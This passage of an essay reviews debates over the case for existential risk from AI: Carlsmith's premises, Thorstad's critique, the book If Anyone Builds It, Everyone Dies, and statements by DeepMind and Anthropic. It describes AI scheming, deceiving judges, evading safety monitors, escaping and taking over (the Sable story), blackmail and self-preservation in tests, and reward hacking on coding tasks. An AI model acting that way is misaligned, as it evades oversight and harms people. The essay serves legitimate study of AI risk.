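Soares also complained that Carlsmith had broken down catastrophe, but not survival, into steps that must all happen. He suggested that humanity might need three things to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone could give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that we have only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith replied that this works only if we need all three. If we had even a 30% chance of surviving when at least one was missing, our overall chance would be about 46%.

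He also argued that some predictions do have many parts. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities of the parts. The skill is in dividing an argument where one part could be true and another false. Carlsmith thought that whether advanced AI arrives, whether alignment is hard, and whether we fail to cope were separate questions, and that a reasonable person could be unsure about each. Soares agreed that some arguments have this structure, but thought that survival was the outcome that needed several things to go right.

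Starting from the ways we could survive doesn't necessarily raise the estimate. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four in *AI Survival Stories*: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or we can reliably detect and disable the ones that do. They think optimists need to explain which of these they are counting on. But we die only if all four fail, so someone who gave each a 50% chance would put the risk at about 6%. Soares could make the same objection to that number.

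### Can a 5% estimate represent people who think the risk is high?

In 2023, Barnett doubted that a 5% estimate could represent people who were much more worried. Carlsmith had already raised his own estimate above 10% by then, but he had announced the change only in a brief note, so the report still argued for the lower figure.

Barnett's worry is more serious for the reasons behind the numbers. Soares accepted Carlsmith's framing of the problem, but his confidence came from beliefs Carlsmith doesn't share. Soares thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to kill everyone, so we would rarely get a warning of that size. He also thinks we would waste one if it came. COVID was in effect a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he bet that it wouldn't even end research that makes viruses more dangerous.

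Carlsmith found the virus example fairly compelling. But he thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, there would be research bans, and countries might threaten to bomb each other's computing centers. Soares agreed that this might be shocking enough, but he thought it very unlikely that an AI would be able to kill 50 million people but no more.

A critic could therefore show that Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is too high, because early disasters would alert people to the danger, and still not have answered Soares. Critics would do better to use Carlsmith's premises to find the one they dispute, then look up the arguments of the people who give it 95%.

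Other researchers already use the premises in this way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) has an appendix that matches the review's claims to Carlsmith's. The match isn't exact. For example, the review adds a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AIs and whether they are still in training.

Numbered premises also make misreadings easier to correct. Yudkowsky once mocked the report for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI (AI that acts on its own plans). Another forum user pointed out that premise 2 is about *strong incentives* to build systems with all three APS properties, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The same user agreed with Yudkowsky that the report suffers from the multi-stage fallacy, and was surprised by how little Carlsmith says about what counts as a strong incentive.

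The numbers can also make the argument look more complete than it is. Carlsmith gives premise 1 a probability of 65% but takes it from forecasts that he doesn't discuss in the report. He gives his highest probability to premise 6, which he says he hasn't thought very much about. A critic who attacks either premise is mostly attacking an estimate, because the report contains little argument for either.

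### What Thorstad disputes and concedes

Thorstad reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy and devoted three parts of the blog series *Exaggerating the risks* to it. Thorstad's 2026 paper on power-seeking treats Carlsmith's six premises as a leading formulation of the argument and concentrates on the third and fourth, which both rely on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith claims that an AI without roughly the right objectives would probably favor seeking power. Garfinkel had already described this claim as essentially the traditional instrumental convergence hypothesis in his review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*.

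Thorstad concedes that power would help almost any agent, and in 2023 said this was true even of toddlers and toads. He disputes the stronger claim that AIs would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. In his view, an AI misaligned enough to do that would care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowering us to achieve it.

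The known failures are much milder. One AI, rewarded for having few visible unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to chop trees quickly where they were plentiful, and kept doing so where it wiped out the forest. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as AIs learn from a wider range of situations. Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favor keeping one's options open, and so favor power, but Thorstad argues that their theorems don't establish the strong claim either.

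Thorstad has "no doubt" that some wrongly specified or wrongly learned goals may arise and go undetected. The paper concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong version of instrumental convergence. That isn't enough to justify the 0.1% that Thorstad gave premise 3 in the earlier review. A claim that nobody has established might still have a 20% chance of being true, and with 20% for premise 3, Carlsmith's total would be 2.6%.

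Carlsmith anticipated part of the criticism. He distinguishes between AI seeking some power and AI taking all of it, and thinks AI probably wouldn't take all of it even if its power-seeking had already done enormous damage. He also says an AI might seek power in unintended ways but be unwilling to harm people directly to get it.

He could also reply that premise 5 is about the combined power-seeking of all AI systems. Thorstad observes that most people want a salary and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. But if a million AIs each took slightly more control than they should, they could leave us with very little, even if none of them wanted to rule anything. A proponent would still have to explain why we couldn't take the control back.

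Thorstad restates the six premises without making each one conditional on those before it, and says so in a footnote. This is fine for discussing them one at a time, but Carlsmith's wording is better for readers who want to assign their own probabilities.

### The main alternatives

The 2025 version of Carlsmith's report appeared in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection that Thorstad co-edited. It is less than half as long as the original and keeps the same basic argument. In the conclusion, Carlsmith compares building advanced AI to creating a second advanced species that we don't yet understand and may not be able to control. Critics should check this version for his more recent wording and use the original for the footnotes, where he explains many of the exceptions.

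Four other works cover parts of the case in more detail or put the whole of it in a different form.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines whether ordinary training would produce AIs that scheme. He puts the chance at about 25% if the AIs have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. Critics dispute the "counting arguments" that he partly relies on. Scheming bears mainly on premise 3, because a scheming AI is dangerous but looks safe enough to deploy.

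Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) covers roughly premises 3 to 5 for one method of building AI, in which a company trains a single model on a wide variety of tasks and rewards it when human judges like the results. Cotra argues that the model would learn to deceive the judges whenever that earned a better score, and that once powerful enough, it would score even better by taking control. The argument assumes that companies are racing each other, in addition to the lack of countermeasures that bothered Barnett.

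*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, explains how modern training could produce the behavior in premises 3 and 4. An AI might learn to exploit errors in how people score it, acquire goals that carry over to new situations, and then seek power to achieve them. The paper covers when this would happen and how society would respond in much less detail, so it suits a critic who knows machine learning and wants to dispute the mechanism.

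The philosopher Leonard Dung sets out the whole case in a 2024 paper, which he wrote partly because critics had no canonical text to answer. Dung argues that by 2100 we will be able to build AI that could disempower us, that somebody will build such AI, that some of it will be misaligned, that the misaligned AI will try to disempower us, and that it will succeed. These premises logically imply that humanity *will* lose control.

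A critic can reject that conclusion by doubting a single premise, but may still be left with a large risk. Dung uses "capable" to mean that the AI would succeed if it tried, so the last premise is true more or less by definition. Someone who gave each of the first four premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, would still put the risk at 41%. Because of Dung's definition, a critic who expects people to defeat a hostile AI has to attack the first premise instead of the last.

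Dung's argument is the better target for testing whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Carlsmith's is better for most other purposes, because he gives separate probabilities for a trillion-dollar disaster and for losing control completely. Dung also has no separate premise about how people would respond to a first disaster, which is one of the main things Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about.

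## Has If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies become the standard text?

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (published 16 September 2025) for general readers. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. They present this outcome as very nearly certain and, unlike Carlsmith, don't set out numbered premises.

Ten weeks after the book came out, three prominent critics called it the closest thing yet to a standard statement of the risk case. It deserves that role for its authors' view but not for everyone else's, because many reviewers who share the authors' fear of AI think they are too confident, and some think the book leaves out the arguments that would justify that confidence.

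### The argument in three parts

Part I explains why superintelligence would be dangerous. It includes a parable, quoted in Scott Alexander's review on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, in which the gods who made each species play a game against each other. The god of the hominids announces that the game is nearly won, and the other gods can't see how. Hominids have no claws or poison, and the god of the redwoods points out that nothing in their bodies makes rocket fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares think we are now in the position of the other gods.

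Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AIs through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can put the right values in by hand. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page of the book's online supplement, summarizes the next three chapters. They argue that training an AI to be effective also trains it to pursue things, in a way that looks from outside like wanting, that what it wants will be at least slightly different from what anyone intended, and that those small differences will be enough to make it prefer a world without us.

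Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second of these claims with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep its users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat all day about how much fun they're having. If Mink prefers artificial chat partners, it kills us and talks to them instead. Or it might prefer strings of nonsense that trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation does. They expect real AIs to have many such quirks, which we could no more predict from their training than we could have predicted the peacock's tail from natural selection.

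Part II is a story about an AI called Sable. Its developer, Galvanic, runs it on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours to work on hard math problems. Sable starts to think in a new way that Galvanic's safety measures don't detect. It answers the problems in a way that will make the next round of training strengthen its wish to escape, and it avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis because that would attract attention. Copies of Sable get out, steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit people, some of whom believe it is their boyfriend. They release a virus that feels like a light cold and gives its victims an average of twelve cancers a month later. Humanity hands over more and more computing power in the search for cures, until Sable can make itself superintelligent and no longer needs humans.

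In Part III of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current plans would fail and say what to do instead. Their main reason is the "first critical try" from Yudkowsky's 2022 list. Steven Adler explains their comparison with space probes in his review. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere on Earth, and NASA's Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its engineers didn't anticipate everything it would meet. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that bans further progress toward superintelligence. The treaty would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, and signatories would be prepared to bomb data centers that broke the rules.

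The supplement is a large website, organized by chapter, for questions the book leaves out. *Resources for Chapter 1* tells readers that the book already covers whether there is a limit to how smart something can get, and invites them to submit other questions. *Resources for Chapter 6* adds material on technologies that a superintelligence might develop. The authors also used the website for their list of evidence from real AI systems and for their position on how fast AI will improve. Critics who read only the printed book will miss both, and the authors can add to the website after critics have answered it.

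### "A canonical case for AI doom"

Matthew Barnett asked the Effective Altruism Forum for a text in 2023 and found one in November 2025. He and his colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, still thought that no single text united people worried about AI. But they considered Yudkowsky the central figure among those people, and wrote that his new book came "closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom". This is a reason to think that the book is influential and gives its authors' settled view, but not that other proponents endorse it.

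One of Barnett and colleagues' two main objections was that the book contains almost no evidence. The chapter on why AIs will be misaligned has a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about Mink, but effectively no research on real systems. Barnett and colleagues wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about today's AIs, not proof that an evil superintelligence already exists.

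In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehavior as signs of "alien drives". They cite models that blackmailed people in tests, chose to kill someone in a hypothetical scenario to preserve themselves, and cheated on coding tasks. They also cite Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update, and chatbots driving some users to delusion and suicide. Barnett and colleagues replied that all of this behavior is human.

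That is a good answer to the word "alien", but it isn't very reassuring. Blackmail by an AI is harmful even if its motives are human, and most of us wouldn't want a vastly more powerful Hitler. The list does fit both theories, though. People also cheat when nobody is checking, so a model's cheating on coding tasks is weak evidence about whether its motives are strange.

Barnett and colleagues also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss chatbots' friendly behavior as weak evidence on the grounds that companies train them to be friendly. They compared this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. The cookies are compatible with a plot, they argued, but nobody should believe in one without specific evidence.

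Friendly behavior from a chatbot is weaker evidence than the cookies because training selects for it, much as job interviews select for applicants who say they love teamwork. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI with good goals gives a friendly answer 99.9% of the time and one with bad goals does so 99% of the time. A friendly answer is then almost no evidence either way, but the AI with bad goals is ten times as likely to give an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore give more weight to misbehavior than to friendliness without being inconsistent. They still need a reason to expect goals that would lead an AI to kill everyone, because friendly answers produced by training don't suggest such goals.

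Calling the theory unfalsifiable is also in some tension with a claim by Barnett and colleagues. They say the theory would most naturally predict that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which they said rarely, if ever, happened. If the theory does predict that, it can be tested and had done badly by late 2025; otherwise, the lack of plots isn't evidence against it.

Like Pope, Barnett and colleagues rejected the comparison with evolution because evolution can act only on the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They thought training was more like bringing up a child. A child raised where everyone considers it immoral to charge interest on loans will very probably think so too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that developers don't set each connection individually but choose a fairly simple scoring rule and a standard method of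 updating, which would easily fit into DNA. This is a fair point about the scoring rule, but it leaves out the training data, which developers also choose and which has no equivalent in evolution.

The other main objection was that the book gives no good reason why we couldn't make AI safe by trial and error, as we did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a sharp line between the time before an AI can kill us and the time after, but Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they say AIs will pass through a similar stage in which we can watch for problems and fix them. OpenAI had made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing what went wrong.

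In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to raising unfriendly dragons that you hope to enslave. In their analogy, the dragons will roast you once they mature, however slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues answered that dragons don't exist, so we have no idea whether raising them slowly would help. Their own comparison with Microsoft also has a problem, because an AI as hard to shut down as Microsoft might be about as hard to correct. Still, they identified the step on which Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence depends, and reviewers who were much more worried about AI objected to the same step.

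### Should critics have improved the argument first?

A forum commenter called Tristan was disappointed that the critique didn't answer the best version of the case for AI doom. Tristan found the general case rather convincing but thought the book presented it poorly. Tristan thought the lack of a standard text was no excuse, because the critics could have drawn on several texts, as academics do. Tristan and some friends had found flaws in the book, much as Barnett and colleagues had, and then repaired the argument with ideas from elsewhere.

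One of Tristan's repairs was to drop the claim that AIs will have alien preferences. A superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because that person would want different things from the rest of us. The argument then requires only that an AI optimize for something other than what humanity as a whole wants. Tristan attributed this version to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, among others.

Another commenter, Yarrow, replied that strengthening somebody's view can easily turn into inventing a new one. Yudkowsky and Soares do believe that AIs will have alien preferences, and would strongly object to a version of their argument that dropped this claim. Yarrow also thought it reasonable to assume that their most recent and most carefully written version of the argument was their best. Scholars compare different versions of an argument by Aristotle, but hardly anyone does this for living writers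 who have just published a book on the subject.

Yarrow seems right about what Yudkowsky and Soares think. Tristan's repair removes a disputed premise, but it still relies on an AI that pushes its goal to the limit, an assumption that critics of Bostrom had been disputing for years. The repaired argument also existed only in a conversation among friends, so nobody could have quoted it. Yarrow sensibly suggested that Tristan publish it.

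Tristan was right about the scope of the critique, however. Barnett and colleagues begin, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world", and then answer two of those critics. That would be enough for a book review, but an answer to everyone who thinks Mechanize's work is dangerous also has to consider people who reach that conclusion without assuming that AIs will have alien preferences. Yarrow conceded that refuting the book wouldn't refute the AI safety community as a whole.

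The thread also suggests that more people knew of the book than had read it. One participant who wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to use more evidence hadn't read the book and was relying on their podcast appearances.

### Does the book need an intelligence explosion?

Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, worries about superintelligence herself but thought the book made a bad case for doing so. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she complained that Yudkowsky and Soares depend on a premise they hardly mention. As first published, her review called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows", although it gets only two sentences in the book's introduction. She advised anyone who wanted to know why Yudkowsky expects us all to die to read his old blog posts for "the real argument".

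Collier thinks the premise matters because it supports the claim that we get only one try. Solving a hard technical problem is almost impossible if you can't learn from your mistakes. But we can learn from the mistakes we make with today's AIs, unless a superintelligence will be so different that we can't apply what we learned. A sudden explosion would make such a difference plausible. If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, she thinks we will have more than one try.

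Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title), working through a summary of the book by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. The summary's first four points are that AI will eventually surpass us, its mind will be alien, we can't simply train it to be nice, and it will want power. Harms argued that these hold however fast AI develops. He defended the fifth point, that we get only one try, by comparing it to deflecting an asteroid discovered too late for a second mission. Everything we had learned about spacecraft would be useful, but we would still have only one chance, because failure would kill everyone however familiar the technology was.

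Collier replied in the comments that she had chosen the most extreme wording and now agreed it was inaccurate. She stood by the narrower claim that the book's argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. The online review now says "fast takeoff" instead of "intelligence explosion", so people who quote the original wording are attacking a position she has dropped.

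The Sable story supports each of them on a different point. Vaniver (2025), who shared *More Was Possible* on LessWrong, notes that on page 135 Sable considers improving itself into a superintelligence but decides it can't yet, because it doesn't know how to make sure a smarter version would keep its goals. Sable takes control of the world first and becomes superintelligent afterwards, so the story has no intelligence explosion at the point where Collier said the argument needed one.

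The book's Sable scenario does include a sudden jump in ability. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the scenario with AI in Context's own retelling, quotes the relevant pages. Galvanic, Sable's developer, uses a new method that lets Sable think better the more machines it runs on, and nobody knows in advance what it will be able to do. Over sixteen hours, Sable has more than a trillion thoughts, which would take a person about fourteen thousand years even if each were worth only one word. On pages 121 to 123, its thoughts turn into something like a different language, and a safeguard that worked on earlier models doesn't go off.

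One commenter told Collier that this was less abrupt than she made it sound. Earlier versions of Sable had already thought about avoiding retraining, and Galvanic's engineers had deliberately built it to reason in numbers instead of words. Real companies have also combined several big advances in one new model. Collier accepted part of this but pointed out that Sable develops its new way of thinking by itself, beyond what the engineers had built.

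Alexander had the same doubt as Collier. He said the new method "feels like a deus ex machina", because it turns a gradual story with many competing AIs into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares should defend the method if they consider it likely, because this is where they disagree with more moderate people. Otherwise, it is hard to see why they included it.

Their supplement partly answers this. They say they picked this setup because it is plausible and easy to write. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they were trying to write an especially slow scenario and could have had Sable jump straight to superintelligence. AI in Context told the story without the new method in a 40-minute video, where Sable runs as many separate copies that reason in words, much as current models do. This suggests that the story doesn't need Sable's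 particular inventions, though it doesn't show how likely any version of the story is.

In the supplement's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that rapid self-improvement is "decently likely" but that their arguments don't require it. The arguments require only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they add that extra time helps only if humanity uses it to change course.

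So a critic has to answer a different argument depending on which text counts as the authoritative one:

| Text | Role of a rapid jump in ability | What a critic has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old blog posts, as Collier reads them | One AI improves itself until it outclasses all of humanity | The intelligence explosion |
| Printed book | Two sentences in the introduction and a sudden jump in the Sable story | The claim that we get only one try |
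| Supplement | Likely enough to worry about, but unnecessary | The claim that slow progress wouldn't save us |

Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth would seriously weaken the argument in the first row but affect the other two much less.

The blog posts wouldn't settle the matter even if everyone agreed to use them. Collier remembers Yudkowsky arguing in 2006 that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself. Harms remembers only the claim that nobody knew how to write the right values into an AI or how to design a process that would find them. Yudkowsky also used to warn that an AI might get nearly all human values right and still ruin the future by missing one or two, such as music or freedom. He says the book doesn't stress this because current methods are too crude to get that close. A critic who followed Collier's advice could spend a long time refuting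 an argument that Yudkowsky no longer relies on much.

It would be wrong to say that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a fast takeoff as a premise, because they say they don't. But their conclusion might still depend on one. Collier knows that Yudkowsky denies needing a fast takeoff, and replies that without some radical break, she can't see why our efforts *must* fail.

She is right, as the asteroid example shows. Having only one try makes failure more serious without showing that it is likely. NASA landed Viking 1 on Mars in 1976 at its first attempt, because what engineers had learned on Earth and on the Moon carried over well enough. To show that alignment will almost certainly fail, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that lessons from weaker AIs will carry over badly. Vaniver, who is sympathetic to them, thinks they do claim this at the start of chapter 10, and that "irrelevant" is probably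 the right word for how they see current work, though "insufficient" might be clearer.

Harms eventually agreed that the book doesn't show that we would certainly die. He hoped it would persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous, and said he would be surprised if anybody became as confident as Yudkowsky just from reading it. Collier would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of us all dying is unacceptably high. They still disagreed about how easily a misaligned superintelligence could take over. Collier said that biologists she had spoken to were extremely skeptical that an AI could engineer anything like the book's weapons without many slow laboratory experiments.

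### Reviewers who were already worried

Alexander put the chance of AI doom below 25% and guessed that MIRI put it at around 95% to 99%, but he still recommended the book as a good introduction for ordinary people. Collier reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also recommended it, despite being much less certain than its authors. She disagreed with them both, because she didn't think that everything that gets people worried about AI is helpful. A reader who accepts the book's argument will want to stop AI development, whereas one who accepts a milder argument may want to fund safety research at AI companies.

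The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important" but was disappointed by the book. He had seen it as the authors' chance to give the strongest version of their arguments, and found those arguments worse than he had expected. He put the risk at between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition. He favored many measures that would each help a little, including some that would slow AI down, and thought the book might lead people to neglect them or to give up.

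MacAskill was thinking of a conversation in which he tried to interest someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development and thought that was a dumb idea. MacAskill suspected that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was largely responsible. A famous text can come to represent people who never endorsed it, even if no critic treats it as canonical.

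Bensinger, who had supplied Chalmers with premises in 2023, wrote a long reply. He said MacAskill had misread the book on the speed of progress. In Bensinger's view, it says little about a fast takeoff because its thesis doesn't depend on one, and slower progress would be better only as driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one. He also said the authors consider current safety work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill answered that this made their confidence harder to understand. If the work is relevant, he argued, they need to explain why more of it, with help from AIs and extra time, couldn't make a real difference to the risk.

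Bensinger had misread MacAskill in turn, thinking he wanted governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he didn't think that. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, had already told Bensinger that this was a ridiculous description of MacAskill's views. MacAskill admitted that he had worded one sentence about regulation badly. To keep his own biases from making him misread the book, he had asked GPT-5 Pro to summarize its argument from a PDF.

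Bensinger then complained that someone who read only MacAskill's short review would never guess how much he agreed with MIRI. MacAskill seemed to accept that the situation was alarming and that governments should monitor computing power and be able to slow development down. Bensinger thought these claims mattered more for what anyone should do than whether the risk is 30% or 95%. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to put the strongest claim at the center of their book, so reviewers could reasonably respond to it.

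Shlegeris is right that reviewers can fairly ask a book with "everyone dies" in its title for an argument that everyone will. But Bensinger had a point that readers can take too much from such criticism. If a reviewer shows that a 95% risk should really be 10%, many people will hear only that the book was wrong, even though a 10% risk is still enormous. MacAskill could have prevented this by giving his own estimate in the review.

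### Do critics now cite it by default?

Papers on superintelligence and extinction now commonly cite the book. An early example is *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), which pairs it with *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. The paper criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for neglecting current technical constraints. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) also cites the book.

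Scholars have also begun to list the book's premises, which the book itself doesn't number. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) offers what it calls one interpretation of the book. The main claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence using current techniques, it will cause a "civilisational catastrophe". Four other claims together support this one, including the claim that current techniques can reach superintelligence.

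This is a useful start, but it changes the argument in two ways. The new conclusion is weaker than the book's title, because a civilizational catastrophe could leave survivors. And a claim about what happens *if* anyone builds superintelligence doesn't need the premise that anyone can. That premise explains why we should care, and refuting it would make the danger less urgent without showing that superintelligence would be safe.

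The same paper suggests that the book's claim could instead serve as a counterargument when a developer says that its AGI will be safe enough. The claim wouldn't then need to be nearly certain, just as a 10% chance of collapse is enough reason to keep a bridge closed. The parts of the book that look weakest as proof of extinction might therefore still be strong enough to show that a developer hasn't established that its AGI will be safe enough.

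Researchers still cite other texts for individual steps of the risk case. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) has an appendix on critiques of the intelligence explosion that cites Chalmers and the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky but not the book. That is sensible, because the book barely defends an explosion. Thorstad took the premises for a 2026 paper on power-seeking from Carlsmith and responded to Yudkowsky and Soares in a separate blog series.

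## Do statements by AI companies, experts and official bodies make the case?

The *Statement on AI Risk* has the best-known supporters of any text on the subject. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement in May 2023. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

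The organizers wanted to make it easier to voice such worries and to show experts how many others shared them. Including an argument would have worked against this, because every added premise would have reduced the number of signatures. The sentence can be signed both by people who fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus and by people who fear a misaligned superintelligence. The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023) noted that the signatories hadn't clarified what might become extinct. The statement is good evidence that many experts endorse a conclusion, but it doesn't show which argument for it they accept.

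### How critics supplied the missing argument

Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, soon criticized the statement in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*. The statement contained no reasoning for Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues to quote, so they supplied the reasoning themselves.

They disputed the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by changing the atmosphere, they noted, and many of the animals that died were likely more intelligent than plants. One species usually destroys another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and they argued that AI does none of these. They also argued that AI depends on us for chips and electricity, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep us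 alive. That could change if machines ran every mine, power plant and chip factory, but they said people would see this coming and could step in.

Richards and colleagues don't name anyone who argues from competition between species. Proponents do compare us to gorillas, but mostly as an illustration. They expect conflict mainly because of instrumental convergence, which Richards and colleagues never discuss by name. The critics come close when they allow that a superintelligence with a fully automated economy might consider humans a drain on resources. This is roughly Bensinger's first premise, plus the condition that one of his readers wanted to add. The real disagreement is therefore about how soon machines could do without us and whether anyone would intervene in time. If the critics had started from a text that argues for the risk, they could have devoted the essay to those questions.

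The second argument they supplied was a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. Their objection to the wager is sound, but few signatories would need it to make their case. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is finite and still a good reason to act.

They also inferred that most AI researchers must consider extinction very unlikely, because otherwise they would want to stop the research. That inference looks weaker now. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. People can believe a technology may kill everyone and still think it's better to help build it than leave it to others.

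The signatories said explicitly that preventing extinction should be a global priority, so critics could answer that claim without reconstructing an argument. Richards and colleagues replied that governments have limited attention and should focus it on surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs, though they didn't want research on existential risk to stop. This is a fair criticism of the sentence as written, but its strength depends on how likely extinction is.

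### Google DeepMind: a plan that assumes gradual progress

AI companies have published much longer documents. The most systematic is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They state five assumptions and give reasons for each:

- Current methods of building AI will continue for the time being.
- AI won't stop improving at the human level.
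- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030.
- AI that automates research could make progress accelerate.
- Progress will be roughly continuous, with no large jumps in ability unless computing power or research effort also jumps.

The paper then explains how badly chosen rewards and wrongly learned goals could cause misalignment, but most of it is about what to do. It proposes training models to be safe, but also monitoring and restricting them so that a model that turned out to be unsafe couldn't do much harm.

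They treat the permanent destruction of humanity as a clear example of severe harm, but they don't argue that it is likely or give a probability. Their purpose doesn't require one, just as an engineer can design a sprinkler system without estimating the chance of a fire.

They disagree most sharply with Yudkowsky over the last assumption, that ability rises gradually. If it does, developers can test their defenses on each system before building a slightly stronger one. Yudkowsky expects the defenses to fail at the first critical try, however well they worked before. In 2022, DeepMind's alignment researchers had already rejected his argument for a pivotal act.

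### Anthropic: from three scenarios to a country of geniuses

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defends the premise of rapid progress at the greatest length. The computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold each year, and Anthropic's founders had helped discover "scaling laws", which showed that models improved predictably with more computing power. The company thought it was more likely right than wrong about rapid progress.

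It gives less support for the claim that AI would be dangerous. Its main analogy is that a chess grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. This makes it plausible that we would overlook a very capable AI's mistakes, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to have bad goals. Anthropic leaves open whether it would, and describes three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are already mostly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but hard work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the safety problem is essentially unsolvable.

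Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable in principle, so his view doesn't fit Anthropic's pessimistic scenario. It is closer to the one Anthropic calls "near-pessimistic", in which the right response could include halting AI progress while safety research catches up. He would certainly agree with Anthropic's warning that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists.

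Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He explicitly assumes that AI will soon outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and asks readers to imagine a "country" of 50 million such AI geniuses in a data center. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the risk depends on whether it would.

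Amodei rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AIs seek power. He says it assumes that an AI pursues a single narrow goal, whereas real models learn a wide range of humanlike personalities from text, and later training selects among them. But he accepts a weaker argument for danger, which is that models behave strangely for many reasons and some of this behavior will be coherent, persistent and destructive. For example, an AI might decide that exterminating us is justified because we eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

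This argument doesn't rely on instrumental convergence, so critics would still have to answer it even if everything in Thorstad's 2026 paper were right. It also has some experimental support. Anthropic told a Claude model not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. The model cheated, decided it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic fixed this by telling the model that it should cheat whenever it could and that this would help researchers understand the environments. I doubt anyone would have predicted either the problem or the solution from first principles. The episode supports Amodei's claim that training is unpredictable, but in this case developers also found and fixed the fault while it was still harmless.

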